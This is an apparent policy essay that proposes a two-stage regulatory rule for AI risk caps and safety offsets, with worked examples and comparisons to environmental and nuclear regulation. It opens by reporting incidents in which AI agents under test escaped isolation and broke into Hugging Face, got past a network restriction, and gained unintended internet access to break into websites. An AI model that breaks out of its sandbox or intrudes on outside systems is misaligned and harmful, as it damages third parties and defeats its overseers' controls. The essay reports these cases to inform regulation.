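In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them.

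OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra*, from September, explains that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. When it expanded Daybreak, OpenAI mentioned that it had also moved some of its cyber tests into isolated environments with better security and strict monitoring.

| Step | Repair or possible offset? |
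|---|---|
| Containing the agents | Repair, because it stopped the breach |
| Pausing training | Temporary mitigation at source while OpenAI worked on repairs |
| Isolating and monitoring later tests | Repair, because it restores the missing protection |
| Restarting training on 28 August | Neither, because it ends the pause |
| Publishing what went wrong | Possible offset, if other developers fix similar weaknesses |
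| Expanding Daybreak on 10 August | Possible offset, if defenders fix flaws they would otherwise have missed |

OpenAI's two-week pause shouldn't earn credit against a later risk, because it only avoided adding more risk while it lasted, and companies have to keep dangerous tests isolated anyway. When training restarts, safety depends on the new controls. OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network restriction, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The August controls may have prevented other incidents, but restarting training didn't prove that OpenAI had solved the problem.

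Daybreak's expansion addresses the right hazard. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that it came days after OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. The expansion would still be a weak offset for the intrusion, because OpenAI had launched the programme two months before the agents broke in, so much of the work would have happened anyway. The defenders who benefit may also have no connection to Hugging Face or its users.

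thezvi writes that information about the intrusion led Anthropic to review its own tests, in which its models had gained unintended internet access 141,006 times and had broken into real websites in three incidents. This may be the best example in the four cases of one company's disclosure reducing another's risk. But Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could claim only part of the credit.

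### Slower development at Anthropic since October

Developers have also begun to accept that safety spending alone may not be enough. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models to give risk prevention time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November.

Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wants to use the time to protect its model weights better and make its models follow its intentions more reliably. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make the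 next one more capable.

These steps mitigate risk at its source. If Anthropic later released a riskier model and cited the six weeks as compensation, it would be claiming credit for security work that the new model needed anyway.

The delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors can have legal consequences, which is some reason to believe the delay is real. Amodei wants the law to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and such an evaluator could compare the original schedule with the date training begins.

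## How to write an offset rule that cannot excuse a breach

In 2026, developers did useful work against some hazards while failing to keep their own safeguards in place against others. A regulator can reward the work without excusing the failures by deciding in two stages. It first checks, without counting any credits, that the developer has met every baseline duty and kept the risk from each hazard under the cap set for that hazard. A developer that passes can then use offsets, but only for the residual risk under the caps.

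This rule is a proposal that combines parts of rules from other fields, and no AI regulator has adopted it. Controls at source come before offsets, as under the Clean Air Act, and a good net figure doesn't excuse a breach, as under the nuclear regulator's Regulatory Guide 1.174.

### Stage one: the gate

The baseline duties might include testing for dangerous capabilities, running the required filters on every platform, guarding the model's weights and reporting incidents. Each duty is pass or fail. Anthropic would have failed the gate while the biological filters on its contractor platforms were off, however many software flaws it was helping to fix.

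A risk cap needs both a severity and a maximum probability. California's SB 53 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a probability above which a developer has to stop. Regulators in other industries do set probability limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. An operator whose risk falls between the two figures has to keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper figure acts as a cap, and offsets for AI would belong only below it.

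Fixed limits and calculated risks are commonly used together. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine hard guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other events are.

Meta's framework already has something like two stages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage in which Meta says it will stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it can't mitigate the danger. Below that threshold, Meta weighs risks against benefits. However, the threshold depends on marginal risk, so a model can stay below it because a rival's model is already dangerous. The gate proposed here would use the full residual risk of the developer's own model, and the regulator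 would compare a cautious upper estimate of that risk with the cap. The regulator would also have to consider the number of developers, because five companies that each stay just under a cap of 4 add a total risk of nearly 20.

### Stage two: the credit formula

If the caps were the only limit, a developer could let its risk rise to the caps with each new model. In stage two, the developer has to cover any rise above a fixed reference level with stronger safeguards or credits. The reference level shouldn't move when the developer releases a new model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can produce a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows without anyone detecting it.

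The regulator calculates the credit for an offset as follows:

Credit = (lower bound of the verified reduction − reduction already required) ÷ trading ratio

The regulator should decide how to calculate the lower bound before any developer applies. Forest-carbon programmes already make a deduction for uncertainty before they pay (Yanai, 2020), but they don't all calculate it the same way. Some base it on the uncertainty in the emissions reduction itself, and another bases it on the uncertainty in emissions before and after the reduction.

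The choice matters when the reduction is small. Suppose hospitals suffered 100 attacks before a patching programme and 90 after it, and each count could be off by about 10. If the errors are independent, the reduction is 10 give or take 14, so the programme may have prevented no attacks.

The deduction can also be too lenient. Murphy's *REDD+ Uncertainty Training* describes a scale that deducts 8% when the uncertainty is between 30% and 60%, and never more than 15%. If a developer claims a reduction of 2 and the lower bound is 0.9, the uncertainty is 55%. The scale would deduct 8% and leave 1.84, about twice the lower bound.

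Next, the regulator subtracts what the developer already had to do. The Clean Air Act allows credit for "incidental" reductions that it didn't require, so a company can sometimes earn credit for a change it made for other reasons. An AI rule should be stricter, because carbon markets have given credit for reductions that would have happened anyway. It should also subtract anything the developer had promised, started or budgeted for before applying for credit.

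The trading ratio makes up for differences that the lower bound doesn't capture, such as when patches don't protect exactly the same people the model endangers. The ratio can't replace verification, just as it can't for carbon credits.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a model that would raise its residual cyber risk from 2 to 3 expected deaths a year. The cyber cap is 4, the other hazards are under their caps, and the developer has met its baseline duties, so it passes the gate. It must then offset the increase of 1 expected death a year.

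The developer offers a patching programme that it says prevents 2 deaths a year. An independent verifier puts the lower bound at 0.9, and the developer already had a duty to prevent 0.3 of those deaths. The trading ratio is 1.5.

Creditable reduction: 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6  
Credit: 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4  
Rise still uncovered: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

The developer can't release the model until it covers the remaining 0.6. It could strengthen the model's own safeguards until residual cyber risk falls to 2.4, or secure another 0.9 in creditable reductions. It could also pay for better evidence. If a trial raised the lower bound from 0.9 to 1.8, the same patches would earn a credit of 1 and cover the whole rise.

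Now suppose the model would also raise biological risk from 0.8 to 1.2, and the biological cap is 1.

| | Cyber | Biological | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference level | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| With the new model | 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Rise | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Cap | 4 | 1 | None |

A regulator that nets the figures would approve the model, because the claimed reduction of 2 is larger than the total rise of 1.4. Under the two-stage rule, the regulator refuses at the gate because 1.2 is more than 1. It would refuse even if the patches saved 20 people a year, so it doesn't need to examine the patching programme.

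If the developer improved its filters enough to bring biological risk down to 0.95, it would pass the gate. It would still have to address the 0.15 rise in biological risk, and it couldn't count the patches toward that.

### Conditions on each credit

The offset has to reduce the same class of hazard that the model increases. The regulator should define the classes in advance, and narrowly enough that an offset protects roughly the same people the model puts at risk. If a model makes attacks on hospitals easier, patches for banking software shouldn't count, even though both concern cyberattacks. Narrow classes will leave developers with fewer offsets to choose from, and some developers will find none.

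The reduction also has to take effect before the added risk begins. EPA guidance (2026) lets agencies approve a new plant before its owner has found the required pollution offsets, if the permit forbids the plant to operate until the owner has secured them. The owner builds at its own risk, and the public is not exposed to the new emissions in the meantime. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer prepare a release while hospitals install patches.

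However, an AI model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The deadline for AI should therefore be the first use that adds the risk, including internal use. A patch should count from the day a hospital installs it rather than the day someone writes it.

Someone independent has to verify the reduction. The carbon-market standards body ICVCM (2026) set conditions for one forest programme that require verifiers to compare important baseline data with other credible sources in their public reports, and to assess whether any sampling was accurate or erred on the side of caution. For a patching programme, the equivalent would be to check the developer's figures against hospitals' own records and insurance claims.

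Anthropic has sensible criteria for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers itself, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. For offsets, the regulator should choose the verifier and pay it from a fee charged to every applicant, so that a verifier can't win more work by being lenient.

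Some reductions won't last, because a software update can bring back an old flaw or a hospital can stop installing patches when its budget shrinks. Each developer should therefore hold a reserve of verified reductions that it can use only to cover such losses. A developer that uses 0.4 in credits might have to keep another 0.1 in reserve. If the losses exceed the reserve, the developer has to find replacements or restrict the model.

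A few uneventful years shouldn't be enough to shrink the reserve. ICVCM told the forest programme to remove an automatic 10% deduction for low year-to-year variation from its assessment of reversal risk. A reserve is of little use for open-weight models, because the developer can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded. The developer should have to offset the increase in risk from such a model with reductions that are very unlikely to reverse.

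Credits should also expire. Salzman and Ruhl note that some environmental markets put expiry dates on permits. A credit for an early patch should end when someone else would probably have fixed the flaw.

The regulator should keep a public account of every credit, listing its claimed reduction, lower bound, deductions, ratio, verifier and expiry date. Otherwise, two developers that paid for the same patches could both claim credit for them. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Some details, such as unfixed flaws, would have to stay secret. For these, the regulator could follow Anthropic's policy for Risk Reports, under which the company discloses that each redaction exists and tries to briefly explain it.

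Finally, credits can't reduce a penalty. Even the EPA's settlement policy gave nothing for projects that a company had already started. If credits counted, a developer could plan to skip an expensive safeguard and reduce the penalty with credits from patches it had already installed. The regulator can still be lenient with a developer that quickly reports and repairs a failure, since that concerns how it handled the breach. The penalty should at least equal whatever the developer saved by breaking the rule.

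The law should state these limits in a sentence that overrides everything else. The Clean Air Act's definition of the strictest emission rate ends with a sentence beginning "In no event", which prevents anyone from using the definition to justify emissions above another federal limit. An AI law could say that in no event does a credit count towards a baseline duty, a risk cap or a penalty.

### Whether anyone can measure the caps

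The most serious objection is that a cap of 1 expected death a year means little if nobody can tell whether a model adds 0.1 or 10. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that current methods are not good enough to compare risks across domains, measure how well mitigations work, or set and enforce precise thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that no widely agreed criteria exist for when an AI risk becomes intolerable.

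Risks depend on each other, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose an attacker has to get past two safeguards, and each fails 1% of the time. Both fail once in 10,000 attempts if the failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same trick defeats both. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that could be related in this way, and that most current models assume none are.

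A regulator that uses netting needs all the estimates that caps require, plus an exchange rate between hazards and a figure for the credit. An error in either of these additional numbers can hide an increase in danger. The difficulty of measuring risk is therefore a reason to be cautious about caps, but a stronger reason to reject netting.

A regulator can also cap something it can test, for instance by requiring that skilled testers get working help with a weapon in no more than one of 1,000 attempts. Such a test measures how well a safeguard works, but not how many people would try to get around it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes to connect the two with a *Bayesian network*, a map of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues explain that the network can include defences, so a regulator could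 use it to estimate what a patching programme achieves. The numbers would still come partly from experts with little historical data.

None of this helps with dangers that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. In the second, which is deeper, they can't even imagine all the relevant events. Loss of control involves both. Engineers in older industries can protect against some unknown failures with hard guarantees, but Touzet and colleagues say that AI models are too opaque for such strong guarantees. The objection therefore remains partly unanswered, and mostly unanswered for loss of control. A regulator would have to rely on baseline duties such as isolation and monitoring, and on its power to stop a release when the developer can't make a convincing case.

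### Careless rivals and cheap safety

A legal cap largely removes the collective-action problem among the companies it covers, because none of them can gain an advantage by ignoring the cap. Anthropic cites this problem as a reason not to bind itself alone, since careless rivals might take the lead if it followed strict rules. It says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

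A country can apply its caps to every model offered there, wherever the company is based. It can't control a foreign company that sells only elsewhere or uses its best model only internally. If such a company took the lead because others had to wait, total risk might rise, and the two-stage rule doesn't prevent that.

A government that believes falling behind is the greater danger could openly raise the cap for every developer. Voters and other countries would then know how much more risk it had accepted. If it instead gave one company credit for unrelated safety work, the official figures would not show the increase in risk.

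Another objection is that the rule wastes cheap opportunities to save lives. A developer just over its biological cap has to spend money on biological safeguards, even if spending it on patches would save ten times as many lives. Salzman and Ruhl cite estimates that the American market in sulphur dioxide permits cut the cost of reducing acid rain by up to 40% compared with conventional rules. They also mention two supporters of environmental markets, Don Elliott and Gail Charnley, who wanted more trading between different pollutants where the benefits were clear.

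The savings on acid rain came from trades within a single pollutant, and the two-stage rule also allows trades within a single hazard. Trades between hazards save lives only if the reductions are as large as the developer says. To make up for the total rise in the worked example, the patches would have to prevent more than 1.4 deaths beyond what was already required, but the regulator could be confident of only 0.6.

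The rule also doesn't stop anyone from buying the patches. A government could pay for them, or require them if they are cheap enough. But governments don't always fund good programmes, and a developer that can't earn credit might not fund them either. Some cheap patches would then never be made, which is a drawback of the rule.

### Pressure to weaken the baseline

Developers would have reason to lobby for a weaker baseline, because it would reduce their duties and let them earn credit for work that used to be compulsory. In the worked example, abolishing the duty to achieve a reduction of 0.3 would raise the credit from 0.4 to 0.6 without any extra patches. Raising the biological cap from 1 to 1.3 would let the second model through the gate.

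Developers could also lobby over details that few people outside the industry follow, such as a broader hazard class, a lower trading ratio or a more generous way to calculate the lower bound. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may try to game definitions and thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden.

Some of this can be made harder:

- The law could keep subtracting every duty that existed when it took effect, even if legislators later repealed the duty.
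- A body that doesn't approve releases could set the caps, so that officials under pressure to approve one model can't adjust them.
- Any looser cap could apply only to applications that arrive at least a year later, which would make it less useful to a company with a model waiting for approval.

These measures would make the rule slower to weaken, but a legislature can always rewrite the law. New York dropped its ban on models with an unreasonable risk before the RAISE Act took effect, and the same could happen to a cap. Companies lobby against safety rules anyway, but offsets give them one more thing to lobby for. A country whose regulators are weak or close to the industry might do better with caps and no offsets.

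### Hazards that should admit no offset

Offsets are easiest to defend for ordinary cyberattacks, because these attacks happen often enough to be counted, most of the damage is recoverable, and a patch can close the same flaw an attacker would use. For now, the rule should allow no offset for three other hazards.

The rule should exclude help with biological or chemical weapons that could kill large numbers of people from offsetting. Jackson and colleagues point out that the treaties on these weapons prohibit some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. Loss of control should also be excluded, since it may be irreversible and nobody has a credible unit for measuring reductions. Automated AI research should be excluded as well, because it could speed up all the other hazards and make the estimates behind their caps out of date within months.

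For these hazards, a developer would have to reverse any rise in risk with safeguards on its own model. In the worked example, it would have to reduce biological risk to the reference level of 0.8, because 0.95 would still be too high. The cap would still matter if new evidence showed that the risk from existing models was greater than anyone had thought.

A large stockpile of vaccines or respirators could reduce the same biological risk that a model increases, and it might save more people than the model endangers. This exclusion still denies the developer credit for it, because a regulator can't yet verify the size of the reduction and a mistake could kill millions of people. The regulator could reconsider if trials and exercises eventually allowed it to calculate a reliable lower bound. In the meantime, governments should build such stockpiles without allowing a developer to add risk in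 return.

### What safety research can earn instead

Developers shouldn't earn release credit when they fund or publish safety research, because its effect is uncertain and usually comes later than the risk. There are good reasons to reward the research in other ways, such as grants. A wasted grant costs only money, but undeserved credit allows extra harm, as with the Indian wind farms.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares ways to make AI companies invest more in safety. In its economic model, audits and fines increase investment without extra public money, but they reduce the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but the government has to pay for them. The model treats all companies using AI as alike, so it doesn't show which would respond most. The rule can still use audits and fines to enforce the baseline,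 and subsidies to pay for research beyond it.

Grants are probably the best form of subsidy for research that would help every developer. The government can specify what it wants, such as a method for making safeguards harder to remove from open-weight models, and require the researchers to publish it. It could pay half the grant at the start and the other half once independent testers confirm that the method works.

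Tax relief is simpler, but companies can claim it for any work they manage to label as safety research. At a 20% rate, a company that relabels $100 million of capability research would gain $20 million. The relief should cover only narrow categories of work, and auditors should check the underlying records.

When governments buy AI services, they could also favor companies with a good record of safety research. An agency that scores bids out of 100 might reserve five points for published safety methods that other developers have adopted. Only developers that have passed the gate should be able to bid, because otherwise the points could help a company in breach win a contract.

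Research can still help a developer release a model once the research produces something that works. If a new filter halves the residual risk of the developer's own model, the developer has more room under the cap and a smaller increase in risk to offset. If other companies adopt the filter, and a verifier can measure how much it reduces a hazard for which offsets are allowed, the developer can apply for credit under stage two.
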